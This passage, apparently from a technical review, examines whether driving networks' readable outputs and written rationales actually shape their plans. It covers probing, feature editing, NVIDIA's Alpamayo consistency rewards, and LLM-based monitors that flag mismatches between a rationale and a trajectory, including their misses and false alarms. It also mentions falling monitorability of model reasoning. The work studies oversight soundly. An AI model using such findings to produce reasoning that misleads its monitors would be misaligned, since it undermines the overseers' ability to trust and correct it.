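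The grid and the embeddings can each nearly replace the other. With decoded boxes alone, the collision rate is about seven times higher than with the embeddings they came from. Part of the difference may be because embeddings can carry lane information that boxes leave out.

The final PARA-Drive design gives the planner the grid, the navigation command and, in one version, the car's own motion. Mapping, motion forecasting and occupancy prediction run beside the planner and send it nothing. They still matter in training because they shape the grid. When Weng and colleagues trained the network without occupancy prediction, the collision rate rose from 0.20% to 0.64%, and the share of plans that left the road rose from 0.32% to 4.19%. Engineers can switch these modules off while the car drives, and the network then runs 2.77 times as fast as UniAD.

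An assessor could therefore delete the stopped vehicle from PARA-Drive's object list and the plan would stay the same. PARA-Drive's readable outputs describe the scene but don't explain the plan. They are about as accurate as UniAD's, and Weng and colleagues say the design doesn't compromise interpretability or safety. Engineers can also run the modules at a lower rate to save time, which would make the list out of date. With two updates a second, a car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 m between them, twice the margin in the stopped-vehicle example. All of these results come from open-loop tests.

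### Planners that relied on their own motion

A planner can also neglect the scene itself, whether or not it has readable outputs. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes how this happens. In its example, the camera can see a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that imitates the driver can learn to brake whenever the light is on. It then matches the recordings very well but fails on the road, where the light comes on only after the car has begun to brake. The network drives better when the dashboard is hidden, even though it has less information. The car's recent motion can mislead a network in the same way, since a car that is already slowing usually continues to slow.

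*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* shows how much the planners of 2023 relied on the car's own motion. In nuScenes, the recorded drives on which researchers tested UniAD, 73.9% of the data is driving straight ahead. A rule that kept the car's current speed and direction deviated from the human path by 0.83 m on average. VAD, one of the leading planners, deviated by 0.37 m when its planning module received the car's own motion and by 1.25 m when neither that module nor its grid did.

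The researchers then gave VAD blank images. Its perception failed completely, but its planning got only slightly worse. When they instead set its speed input to 100 m/s, the trajectories became wildly impractical. Even a perfect detection score would therefore have had almost nothing to do with the quality of this planner's plans.

The problem looked worse than it was because few scenes in the benchmark required a planner to see the road. Weng and colleagues tested planners on 686 moments when the car turned or changed lanes. A network that used only the car's own motion had a collision rate of 0.94%, compared with 0.05% for PARA-Drive, which also used cameras.

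Research planners of 2025 and 2026 still show weaker forms of this pattern. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) designed a small camera planner with the earlier findings in mind. They combined 9,000 images with three route instructions and two histories of the car's own motion, and measured how the planner's internal features changed. The image explained 14.3% of the variation by itself and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs. The remaining two thirds came from the instructions and the car's motion alone. These shares depend on how different the chosen instructions and histories were, so they don't mean that the planner mostly ignores the image. When the researchers edited a green light to red, the planned trajectory changed from driving on to a full stop.

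Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, removed the rear-facing camera from iPad, a 2025 planner, and found no change in the internal features they were monitoring. They suggest that the training data never required the camera. Testing detections from that camera would then provide no evidence about the car's lane changes, even if every detection were correct.

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the reverse problem, where driving policies depended on vehicles that should have made no difference. When they removed all other traffic from simulated scenes, the policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though driving should have been easier. More training data reduced the effect. These studies cover only a few research networks, but developers of commercial systems could run the same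 tests on theirs.

### Reading a quantity and changing it

A probe is a small model trained to recover a quantity from a network's activations. If a linear probe can recover the distance to a stopped vehicle, the activations contain that distance in a simple form. The later layers may still not use it, as with the distilled student that represented distance but braked on time to contact. Koh and colleagues therefore call accurate probing necessary but not sufficient for explaining a network through its concepts. Their probes were also less accurate than a trained bottleneck, with an average error on the x-ray concepts of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck.

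Jeon and colleagues used probing and intervention on three driving policies, one trained by behaviour cloning, one by reinforcement learning, and one trained to predict the paths of several vehicles. Their probes recovered where nearby vehicles would be in one to four seconds. In simulated crashes of the behaviour-cloned policy, the probe's signal for the area around the car became clearly stronger only in the last second. A car at 15 m/s covers 15 m in that time, little more than half the distance it needs to stop. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, but it crashed too rarely for firm conclusions.

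For the intervention, they changed the network's internal representation of one vehicle. If g is that vehicle's representation and w the direction that the probe associates with a particular future position, the edited representation is roughly

g′ = g + αw,

where α sets the strength of the change. In some scenes they moved the predicted vehicle into the car's path, and in others they corrected a wrong prediction. The car's plan changed in 113 of 181 cases, or 62%, with similar rates for all three policies.

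This is good evidence that the predictions influence planning. However, Jeon and colleagues read the changed plan through a second probe rather than from the car's motion, so a change in the decoded plan might not have reached the steering. An assessor would also need to know how often a random edit of the same strength changes the plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose method Jeon and colleagues adapted, made this comparison for a game-playing agent and observed the agent's behaviour over whole episodes.

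### Editing features that nobody named in advance

A pure end-to-end policy has no object list to edit, but researchers can look for meaningful features inside it. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers then examine the scenes that activate each feature, guess what it represents, and strengthen or remove it to see the effect. Gagvani and colleagues cite 2026 work in which Swann and colleagues steered the movements of robot policies this way.

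Gagvani and colleagues compared how each feature in their own planner responded to a picture with how it affected braking. If a feature becomes stronger when a stop sign appears, strengthening it by hand should make the car brake. The two effects had the same direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Their correlation was 0.172, so one explained only about 3% of the variation in the other. Some features therefore respond to a stop sign without having the expected effect on braking, and an assessor who saw such a feature become active could wrongly conclude that the car was about to stop.

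Motzkus and Bernhard edited GTRS, a successor to Hydra-MDP that scores many candidate trajectories, by switching off three features that seemed harmful. The overall driving score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. The original network, without the autoencoder, scored 0.524. The score for staying in the drivable area rose from 0.746 to 0.875, but the score for progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538.

The improvement shows that the driving depended on the three features, but Motzkus and Bernhard don't establish what those features mean, so an assessor couldn't compare them with the world or write a requirement for them. A side output has the opposite weakness, because its meaning is clear but it doesn't influence the driving.

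A feature with a clearer meaning, which responded to a car ahead, also influenced the network's score for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to the training data, where a close vehicle in front often means a junction or a red light. The traffic-light score could therefore be right in a queue but wrong when the car is first at the light, with no vehicle ahead.

### A test protocol

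An assessor who wants to know whether a planner's braking depends on its object list could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the expected response before testing. If the stopped vehicle moves 10 m closer on the list, the planned stopping point should move about 10 m closer too.
2. Measure the accuracy of the list. If its entries don't match the world, changing them says little about how the planner would respond to correct ones.
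3. Edit only the list. Delete a vehicle that is there, and in other scenes insert one on an empty road.
4. Make the same changes to the scene in a simulator, so that the images, the embeddings and the list all agree.
5. Make edits that should have no effect, such as changing the vehicle's colour or moving a car parked down a side street, and add random internal changes of the same size.
6. Let the simulated car carry out the new plan, and record whether it stops.
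7. Repeat the tests in scenes where the planner has failed before, and after every retraining, distillation or compression.

Step 4 provides the baseline. Suppose that removing the vehicle from the scene reduces the planned braking from 6 m/s² to zero, but deleting it only from the list reduces the braking to 4.5 m/s². The deletion then has a quarter of the full effect, which means that much of the information about the vehicle reaches the planner by another route.

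The fraction can mislead when either route alone can make the car brake. A planner that brakes whenever the list or the embeddings show a vehicle will still brake after the vehicle is deleted from the list, because the embeddings still show it. But it will also brake if a vehicle is inserted into the list when the road is empty. The insertion matters more to a safety argument based on an accurate list, since it tests whether a vehicle on the list is enough to make the car brake. The deletion tests whether the car can still stop when the list misses something. The safest planner would brake in both tests, even though the deletion alone would suggest that it didn't use the list.

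The 3/n rule gives the number of insertions needed to support a given failure rate. When a list contradicts the embeddings, the system may still react in a way it wouldn't outside the test. Developers can reduce this problem by including such conflicts in training, as interchange intervention training does.

### Which placements ensure use

Defenders of a strict bottleneck can argue that it makes most of these tests unnecessary, because the planner has no other information about the scene. How much performance the design loses depends on how completely the named values cover what the decision needs. Radiologists use the ten x-ray concepts to grade arthritis, so a network limited to those concepts loses little. Driving has no such agreed list, and PARA-Drive's much higher collision rate with decoded boxes alone suggests that boxes leave out a good deal of what the planner needs.

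A bottleneck may offset some of that disadvantage in unfamiliar conditions. Koh and colleagues trained networks on birds pasted onto backgrounds that matched their species, then changed the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the joint bottleneck misidentified 48.2%. The standard network had learned to rely more on the background, much as a driving network might learn to brake on a certain kind of road.

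Even a strict bottleneck doesn't guarantee that the planner will use the list well. The behaviour-cloning and reinforcement-learning policies that Jeon and colleagues tested receive scene information only as structured data about vehicles and the map, yet they drove worse on empty roads and reacted late to vehicles they were about to hit. A planner behind a bottleneck can also rely on the car's own speed, as VAD did. The assessor therefore still has to run the insertion test, but the result is easier to interpret because no embeddings contradict the edited list.

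When the planner receives both a list and embeddings, the design alone doesn't show whether the planner uses the list, so the assessor needs the whole protocol. PARA-Drive's design is enough to rule out that use, because its planner cannot respond to the list. Whether a written explanation influences the trajectory depends on how the network produces the explanation.

A runtime check could still use PARA-Drive's readable outputs to affect what the car does, if engineers kept the object and occupancy modules running at full rate.

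## Written reasoning as a checkpoint

Some driving models write a sentence about what the car will do and why before producing the trajectory. This rationale is more flexible than an object list, but like any other checkpoint, it must be accurate, used and sufficient. Much of the testing so far has been on Alpamayo, a family of NVIDIA models.

### How Alpamayo-R1 learns to explain and drive

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short rationale, and then plans about six seconds of driving. Let o stand for the images and motion, z for the rationale and a for the trajectory. The first stage of training on rationales imitates examples of both by minimising

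−log π(z, a | o) = −log π(z | o) − log π(a | z, o),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the example. The first term on the right teaches the model to write the rationale. The second teaches it to produce the trajectory, given the rationale *and* the images and motion. The trajectory can therefore depend on the text, but the model can also learn to predict it from o alone. When the car drives, a separate part of the network computes the trajectory from internal representations of all three, so the route around the text stays open.

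The example rationales come from about 700,000 video clips. An annotator first notes possible causes in the two seconds before a decision, then watches the next six seconds, picks the driver's manoeuvre from a fixed list, and writes a sentence linking the causes to the manoeuvre. Language models label most of the clips in a similar way. The procedure prevents a rationale from citing events that happened after the decision. However, the drivers didn't write the rationales and may have braked for different reasons.

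Learning to write these sentences improved the driving. On difficult scenes, the model's best trajectory out of six was 12% closer to the human driver's than that of a version trained on the same clips without rationales. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the share of runs that left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, which NVIDIA reports as a 25% reduction, but with margins of two to three points the difference could be chance. Writing the rationale takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds the model needs for each plan. In those 70 milliseconds, a car at 15 m/s covers about a metre of the 3.75 m it had to spare in the stopped-vehicle example.

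*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning *functional* if it improves the driving and *faithful* if it reflects how the model chose its action. NVIDIA's driving results are evidence of functional reasoning, but an assessor can use the text as a checkpoint only if the reasoning is faithful.

### What NVIDIA's consistency score measures

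NVIDIA found that imitation alone could produce rationales and trajectories that contradicted each other. In one case, the rationale was for the car to stop and then accelerate, but the planned trajectory kept it stopped. NVIDIA therefore added reinforcement learning with several rewards. One is a score from 0 to 5, which a large reasoning model gives each rationale by comparing it with the example rationale. Another measures consistency. A program translates the trajectory into simple actions, such as slowing gently or steering left, and compares them with the manoeuvre in the text. This reward is 1 if they match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. The results below are for a small version of the model.

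| Training | Grade of the text | Consistency | Distance from human path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| With a reward for the text | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| With rewards for text and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| With a safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

NVIDIA's main claim, a 37% improvement in consistency, refers to the rise from 0.62 to 0.85. The second row matters more to an assessor, because rewarding only the quality of the explanations improved them but made them match the driving less well. Someone who read only the text would have preferred the less consistent model.

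Even when a rationale matches the trajectory perfectly, the trajectory can be unsafe. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, 30 m behind a stopped vehicle. The rationale is "decelerate for the stopped vehicle ahead" and the trajectory brakes at 4 m/s². A program that compares kinds of manoeuvre would probably accept the pair. But the car travels 7.5 m before braking starts and needs another 15²/8 m to stop, about 35.6 m in total, so it hits the vehicle at about 24 km/h. The rationale is true and agrees with the trajectory, but it gives no distance or braking rate to check.

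Foutter and colleagues show why consistency can't establish faithfulness either. In their strictest definition, the model computes each step only from the one before it: a scene description from the images, a justification from the description, a decision from the justification, and a trajectory from the decision. If an engineer changes the decision from "keep lane" to "turn right", the trajectory must turn right, whatever the images show. Any model that works this way will produce consistent text, so an inconsistent rationale is evidence of a fault. But a model could also compute the trajectory another way and still write text that matches it.

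### Planners that ignored their own reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, looked for that other route by removing information. They built about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, a dataset of real driving. Each example has camera images, a text description of the car's speed, recent path and route, a written analysis of the scene, and the path the human driver took next. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, on different parts of these examples and scored their plans over three seconds.

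| What the planner had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route, written reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| Images, motion and route | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Motion and route only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Images and written reasoning only | 54.6 | 79.2 |
| Everything, but with the written decision swapped | 92.4 | 92.2 |

In the intervention test in the last row, the researchers waited until the planner had written its reasoning, replaced its driving decision with an incompatible one from another scene, and let it continue. Its score hardly changed. In another test, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path and left the images unchanged. In every sample they inspected by hand, the planner wrote a correct analysis of the scene and then planned a manoeuvre to the opposite side. Two other trained models, LLaVA-1.6 and Omnidrive, depended on motion and route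 in the same way.

Song and colleagues conclude that current training methods leave reasoning and planning disconnected. Their evidence is strong for their own planners but too narrow to support that general conclusion. A planner without images scored as well as the full one, so this benchmark hardly requires seeing the road, let alone reasoning about it. Text can add little when the car's own motion already predicts the next three seconds. They also tried reinforcement learning, which didn't help, but they rewarded accurate plans and correctly formatted output, not agreement between text and trajectory, which NVIDIA's training does reward.

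### Mixed evidence on the Alpamayo models

Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. A human annotator read both rationales for each scene and judged whether they differed and whether each fitted the image. If better driving came from better reasoning, the trajectories should have improved mainly where the text did. Steering did improve most reliably in those scenes, but it also improved where neither rationale fitted the scene and in some scenes where the annotator preferred the earlier rationale. When the two rationales were alike, speed improved by similar amounts whether or not they fitted the scene. The link between the written reasoning and the driving is weak at best, although 200 scenes split into many groups are too few to measure it precisely.

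*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) summarises two tests that found a stronger connection. In VLADriveBench, researchers altered the rationales of several models in simulation and found that the text influenced the actions of Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of Alpamayo-R1, but not those of ORION. Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs and found that trajectories deviated 5.3 times more when the rationale changed. Altering the text directly is the better test, because a disturbance that hides a vehicle from the camera could change both the text and the trajectory without either affecting the other.

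*Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) reports the opposite case, in which changes to the camera image altered an Alpamayo model's action while its rationale stayed the same word for word. The internal change that most affects the action has an overlap of under 2% with the changes that affect the text. This is compatible with the VLADriveBench result, since a trajectory that depends on both the text and the images can be changed by editing either. An assessor therefore cannot treat an unchanged, sensible rationale as a guarantee that the action is still safe.

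Foutter and colleagues try to strengthen the connection between text and action during training. They trained a critic, Pinocchio, to detect contradictions at each step from the image to the trajectory, and used its output as a reward. By their measure, faithfulness rose by 4% compared with the leading method for aligning text and action, and by 18% compared with training on trajectory error alone. The new model was also 1.6 times as responsive as a leading model when the researchers edited rare hazards into or out of a scene. This second result is more useful because it shows how the model behaves when the stated cause changes. The faithfulness score is still based on consistency, which a model can achieve without using its text.

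### A monitor for mismatches, with its false alarms and misses

An assessor could compare the trajectory with the text without knowing what caused the trajectory. If the rationale is "change lane left" and the trajectory keeps the car in its lane, something has gone wrong, whichever of the two is at fault. Yu and colleagues tested whether a monitor could make this comparison while the car drives. They collected 150 pairs of rationales and trajectories from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives.

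Annotators first judged each of the 150 rationales without using the trajectory, and rejected 50. In 43 of those, the text relied on something the images didn't support, such as a "lead vehicle" that was in the next lane. Seven recommended an unsafe manoeuvre and six didn't make logical sense; some failed in two ways. Text about following another vehicle was reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but text about lane changes was reliable in only 16 of 42.

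Of the 100 reliable rationales, 26 came with a trajectory that didn't perform the manoeuvre. That left 74 of the original 150 pairs, just under half, with both a reliable rationale and a matching trajectory. Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so this isn't the rate on ordinary roads.

They then compared several monitors on the 100 reliable pairs. The simplest used fixed rules rebuilt from NVIDIA's description of its consistency reward. The others used an AI model to judge whether the reasoning matched the trajectory. Some of these judges received only the trajectory's coordinates and motion, while others also received the car's position relative to its lane.

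| Monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | Mismatches missed | False alarms (of 74 matching pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 9 | 17 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, coordinates only | 18 | 8 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with lane position | 21 | 5 | 4 |
| Jev 1.14, with lane position | 23 | 3 | 22 |

Lane position matters when checking a rationale against a trajectory because roads bend. In one scene, the rationale was to nudge left around a rubbish bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading, so the judge with only coordinates flagged a mismatch. However, the lane curved right, and within it the car had moved from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left, which matched the rationale.

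The fixed rules missed about two thirds of the mismatches, which raises doubts about NVIDIA's consistency scores. If the original program is as weak as this reconstruction, a set of pairs that scores 0.85 could include many that a human would reject. Yu and colleagues caution that their reconstruction may differ from NVIDIA's program.

A mismatch between text and trajectory is a useful but incomplete warning of danger. Annotators judged nine of the 100 trajectories unsafe, and seven of those nine were mismatches. The best monitor flagged all seven. It missed the other two because they did what the text described, and it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe trajectories. In a separate set of 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, five matched their text, and the same monitor flagged seven of the 15. None of these monitors receives the positions of other vehicles, so they can't directly check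 a claim such as "keep distance".

Speed is another obstacle. With lane position, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another of the judges, typically took 3.75 seconds per pair, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 56 m. Jev 1.14 took about a tenth of a second but raised 22 false alarms. Waiting for two mismatches in a row raised the share of a smaller judge's alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of mismatches it caught from 88% to 60%. People had also removed the unreliable rationales beforehand, and Yu and colleagues have no automatic replacement for this step. They ran the monitors on recorded pairs, so nobody yet knows whether acting on the alarms would make driving safer.

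Developers of general language models also use written reasoning for oversight and face a similar problem. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability, roughly how well an overseer can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. Yu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Duzan and Cooper Stickland, which found that monitors detect a change in behaviour far less reliably when the cause is implicit than when the model has explicit instructions.

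### Written facts as a rule on the trajectory

In *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026), one model writes facts about the scene, and a fixed rule uses them to restrict the paths of a separate planning model. The planner, Drive-JEPA, is an existing end-to-end network that proposes and scores 32 candidate paths, each four seconds long. The researchers froze it, so any change in the driving had to come from what they added.

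The writer is Cosmos-Reason2-8B, a vision-language model that they trained to fill in a fact sheet instead of composing free prose. The sheet gives the state of the traffic light and the distance to its stop line, the gap to the vehicle ahead, the free distance before the first required stop, the free width on each side, the neighbouring lanes, and the positions and speeds of other road users. An assessor can compare every entry with a map or with labels. The rule then removes any candidate path that

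- goes more than half a metre outside the free width,
- comes within half a metre of a listed road user,
- enters an oncoming lane,
- crosses the stop line at a red light, or
- continues more than 3 m beyond the free distance.

The car follows the planner's highest-scoring remaining path. In a second version, the rule keeps the chosen path but shortens it to the free distance plus 3 m.

In the stopped-vehicle scene, a path that continues at 15 m/s covers 60 m in four seconds. If the sheet gives a free distance of 30 m, the rule removes the path for going 30 m too far and records why. But if all 32 candidates break a condition, the planner's original choice stands, and the car could drive into a vehicle that the sheet describes correctly.

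The researchers tested the rule on navhard, a benchmark of 225 groups of difficult scenes that scores planners from 0 to 100 for safety, progress and comfort. Almost any change might improve a planner that often fails, so a higher score alone wouldn't show that the facts helped. To test this, they added a matched control that changes the planner's choice in the same frames but switches to the planner's next-best path without using the facts. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

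| Facts behind the rule | Score | Gain over no rule | Gain over matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | | |
| Written by the model | 43.6 | 2.4 (0.1 to 4.7) | 2.0 (−0.1 to 4.2) |
| Exact, from maps and labels | 45.6 | 4.4 (2.4 to 6.4) | 3.6 (1.7 to 5.6) |

The matched control gained only about 0.4 points, so most of the improvement seems to have come from the content of the facts, but the interval for the content's contribution includes zero and the researchers don't claim it as a finding. Facts taken from another scene scored 3.5 points lower than the model's own (1.0 to 5.9), which shows that the rule responds to what the sheet contains. Exact facts clearly beat their control, which suggests that the rule can turn correct facts into better driving, although a car would never have exact facts.

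Jain and colleagues also gave the facts to two learned components, and neither improved measurably. A network that re-ranks the candidate paths scored 35.5 with the facts and 36.7 without. A retrained version of the planner's final stage scored 39.4 with them and 40.8 without. Both differences are within the margin of error. Removing the facts changed the re-ranker's choice in more than a third of frames, so it did depend on them, but the paths it chose complied with the fact sheet only about half the time. A test that only checks whether an input affects the decision would have passed this component, even though it wasn't using the facts as intended. All these versions scored below the unmodified planner, and the researchers call them weak baselines, so a better learned design might still benefit from the facts.

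The facts added less to a stronger system. A learned path scorer and a component that keeps successive plans consistent, neither of which uses the facts, raised the score from 41.2 to 51.8. Shortening paths to the free distance then added 0.3, well within the noise, and on a benchmark of more ordinary scenes it lowered the score from 90.2 to 88.2. In the 344 ordinary scenes where the original planner failed, shortening paths raised the score by 3.7 points, but in the rest it lowered the score by 2.1. Even in those 344 scenes, facts from the wrong scene gave about the same gain, probably because stopping earlier helps a planner that is about to fail, whatever the reason for stopping.

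### Why a traceable reason is not yet a correct one

The five-condition rule changed the path in 1,221 navhard frames and recorded the fact responsible each time. The simulator confirmed that fact in 40% of those frames, meaning that the rejected path failed the matching safety test, but not in the other 730 or so. An auditor can therefore trace a decision completely, from the sheet to the rule to the path, even when the recorded reason is false. For example, the record for a frame might be "path removed: red light" when the video shows a green light.

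The records also leave out the most dangerous errors. Like any runtime check, the rule can't react to a vehicle missing from its input, so there is no entry to audit. In tests on real images, the model described the road as clear in 20% of scenes that required a stop, and it missed 35% of red lights. An assessor can find such errors only by comparing the sheets with labelled scenes, including scenes where the rule never acted.

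Better average accuracy may not be enough either. After the researchers trained the model further on its most frequent errors, its facts about traffic lights, stop lines and distant vehicles became more accurate, but the rule's gain on navhard fell from 2.4 points to 1.2. The drop may be noise, or the extra accuracy may have come in frames where it didn't affect the path. In the rarest types of scene, the improved model's free distance was within 2 m of the true value about half the time, compared with about nine times in ten for common types.

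Traceability makes these errors easier to work on. Engineers can count how often a false red light shortened a path, then test whether this happens less often in the next version. With an Alpamayo rationale, they would first have to establish that the text affected the trajectory. Jain and colleagues present the record as support for a safety case that still needs separate evidence that each fact is right. The fixed sheet is also less flexible than free text because it has no place for a hazard that its designers didn't list.

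## Whether good component scores mean safe driving, and what structure costs

When Jain and colleagues made their fact-writing model more accurate, the rule that used its facts improved the driving less than before. The smaller gain may have been noise, but it raises the question of whether a better checkpoint score makes a car safer. Developers also worry that a network required to produce readable outputs may drive worse than one that isn't. Most of the evidence on both points comes from small research planners tested on public benchmarks.

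### How a better detector can raise the risk

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are stopped in the car's lane and 980 are parked beside the road. The current detector misses one vehicle in the lane and 69 beside the road, so it finds 93% overall. A retrained version misses four in the lane and 26 beside the road, so it finds 97% overall but is four times as likely to miss a vehicle stopped in the car's lane.

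Averages hide distance errors in the same way. Suppose the planner starts responding when the reported distance to the stopped vehicle falls to 30 m. One detector always places the vehicle 3 m too far away, so the car responds at 27 m and stops with 0.75 m to spare. Another detector is exact nine times out of ten and places the vehicle 10 m too far away the tenth time. Its average error is only 1 m, but when it errs, the car responds at 20 m and hits the vehicle at about 31 km/h. If it had placed the vehicle 10 m too close instead, the car would only have braked early.

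An assessor can count errors on important objects separately, but someone has to decide which objects are important, and that depends on where the car is going. For example, a vehicle parked in a side street matters a great deal if the route turns into that street.

### Scoring a detector by what it does to the plan

Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, use a planner to work out which errors matter. They trained a network on about 1.2 million recorded trajectories to predict where a car will go, given the objects around it. For each scene they run this planner twice, once with the true objects o* and once with the objects A(s) that a detector reports from the sensor data s. The planning KL-divergence, or PKL, adds up the differences between the two predictions:

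PKL = Σ D_KL( p(x_Δ | o*) ‖ p(x_Δ | A(s)) ),

where x_Δ is the car's position Δ seconds ahead and the sum runs over the time steps. The quantity D_KL(p‖q) = Σ p ln(p/q) is zero when the distributions p and q are the same and grows as they move apart. According to *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), the calculation looks up to four seconds ahead, and a perfect detector scores 0.

A reduced version with one time step and two outcomes, stopping and carrying on, shows the effect. With the true objects, the planner gives stopping a probability of 0.98. If the detector misses the stopped vehicle, that probability falls to 0.05, and

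D_KL = 0.98 ln(0.98/0.05) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.95) ≈ 2.84.

If the detector misses a car in a side street instead, the probability might fall only to 0.97, giving a D_KL of about 0.002. Recall counts the two misses equally, while PKL penalizes the first more than a thousand times as heavily.

PKL measures how much the plan changes, though, not how much harm the change does. If the example is reversed, so that the road is clear and the detector reports a vehicle that isn't there, the probability of carrying on falls from 0.98 to 0.05. The score is again 2.84, so a needless stop is scored the same as a collision. The score also depends on the planner. If the planner ignores stopped vehicles, a detector that misses them all gets a perfect score. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023), which also judges perception by a planner's reactions, therefore advises engineers to verify the planner first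 and compare only scores from the same planner.

Other researchers have carried the idea beyond detectors. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) applies it to training prediction models and tests the effect on driving in a simulator. It avoids the KL formula, which assumes some randomness in the controller or the data. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) studies models that imitate a detector's output with less computation. Several of these models appeared to fit the training data about equally well, but a planner's performance differed visibly depending on which one it used.

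All of this suits a modular pipeline, where the planner receives no information about the scene except the detected objects. If a structured end-to-end network also passes embeddings to its planner, an engineer can still calculate PKL with a stand-in planner, but the result only shows how much the detector's errors would affect the stand-in's plans.

### From recorded driving to simulated driving

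Prediction errors measured on recorded drives (open-loop testing) are a poor guide to how a planner drives when its plans control the car (closed-loop testing). *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Dauner and colleagues that found no meaningful correlation between the usual distance errors and closed-loop driving quality. In a planning competition that year, the entry that ranked first in open loop did poorly in closed loop.

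Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven newer planners. UniAD's planned paths were closest to the human driver's, with an average distance error of 0.73 m, but its driving score in simulation was the second lowest, at 37.7 out of 100. Hydra-NeXt had the highest driving score, 65.9, with a distance error of 0.92 m. They report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance error and driving score, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with higher scores. The seven pairs of figures they print give about −0.14. Seven planners are too few for a precise estimate, but either value makes distance error a bad basis for a safety claim.

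NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real recordings, replaces distance with rules. It takes a planned path of four seconds, moves the other road users as they moved in the recording, and calculates

score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)/12,

where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying in the drivable area, TTC for keeping enough time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. A path that leaves the road scores zero however comfortable it is. Wang and colleagues compared this score with results from Bench2Drive, which runs planners in closed loop on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. For the eight planners with results on both, the rank correlation was 0.90.

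That is a real improvement, but the results for individual measures are less reassuring for an assessor. Of the four measures tested, progress had the strongest correlation with the closed-loop score (0.83) and collision avoidance had the weakest (0.45). One reason is that all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for collisions, so there was little difference to rank them by. SafeDrive had the best scores for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, but came only fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues blame penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say that the scoring used for this comparison measures slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit, so their explanation doesn't fit the scoring well.

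Bench2Drive's driving score also measures more than safety. It multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle. A planner that finishes every route but hits one vehicle on each scores 60, while one that hits nothing but stops halfway through each route scores 50. A checkpoint or planning score could therefore predict the driving score very well but predict crashes poorly.

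### Why the two kinds of test disagree

Closed-loop tests expose covariate shift, because the planner has to continue from wherever its last decision left it. Wang and colleagues describe a slightly slow planner that loses about 2% on NAVSIM but, over a whole route, misses a green light, waits through the red and eventually runs out of time. They offer this as a possible explanation and haven't tested it.

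*Lao Siji* (2026) provides some experimental support from training. It adapts openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, and tests it in closed loop on 433 reconstructed scenes. Five rounds of closed-loop training raised the score by 0.142 (interval 0.107 to 0.176) over offline training on recordings alone, and most of the gain came in the first two rounds. Offline training had left a weakness that closed-loop training could reduce.

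Recorded traffic also can't react, so cutting in front of another vehicle can pass as safe. Too much caution can pass as well, because a planner that never enters a gap loses little in a four-second test but may block a junction in a longer one.

The choice of test can reverse a ranking of planners. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained three planners on the same recordings and tested them on Navtest, Navhard and HUGSIM. Navtest has 12,146 real scenes. Navhard has 244 difficult scenes and 4,164 synthetic follow-ups in which other traffic reacts. HUGSIM is a closed-loop simulator built from reconstructed camera recordings, and none of the planners had trained on its scenes.

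| Planner | Navtest | Navhard | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 89.0 | 31.7 | 24.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 91.9 | 35.8 | 28.6 |
| RAP (reimplemented) | 83.7 | 49.2 | 10.3 |

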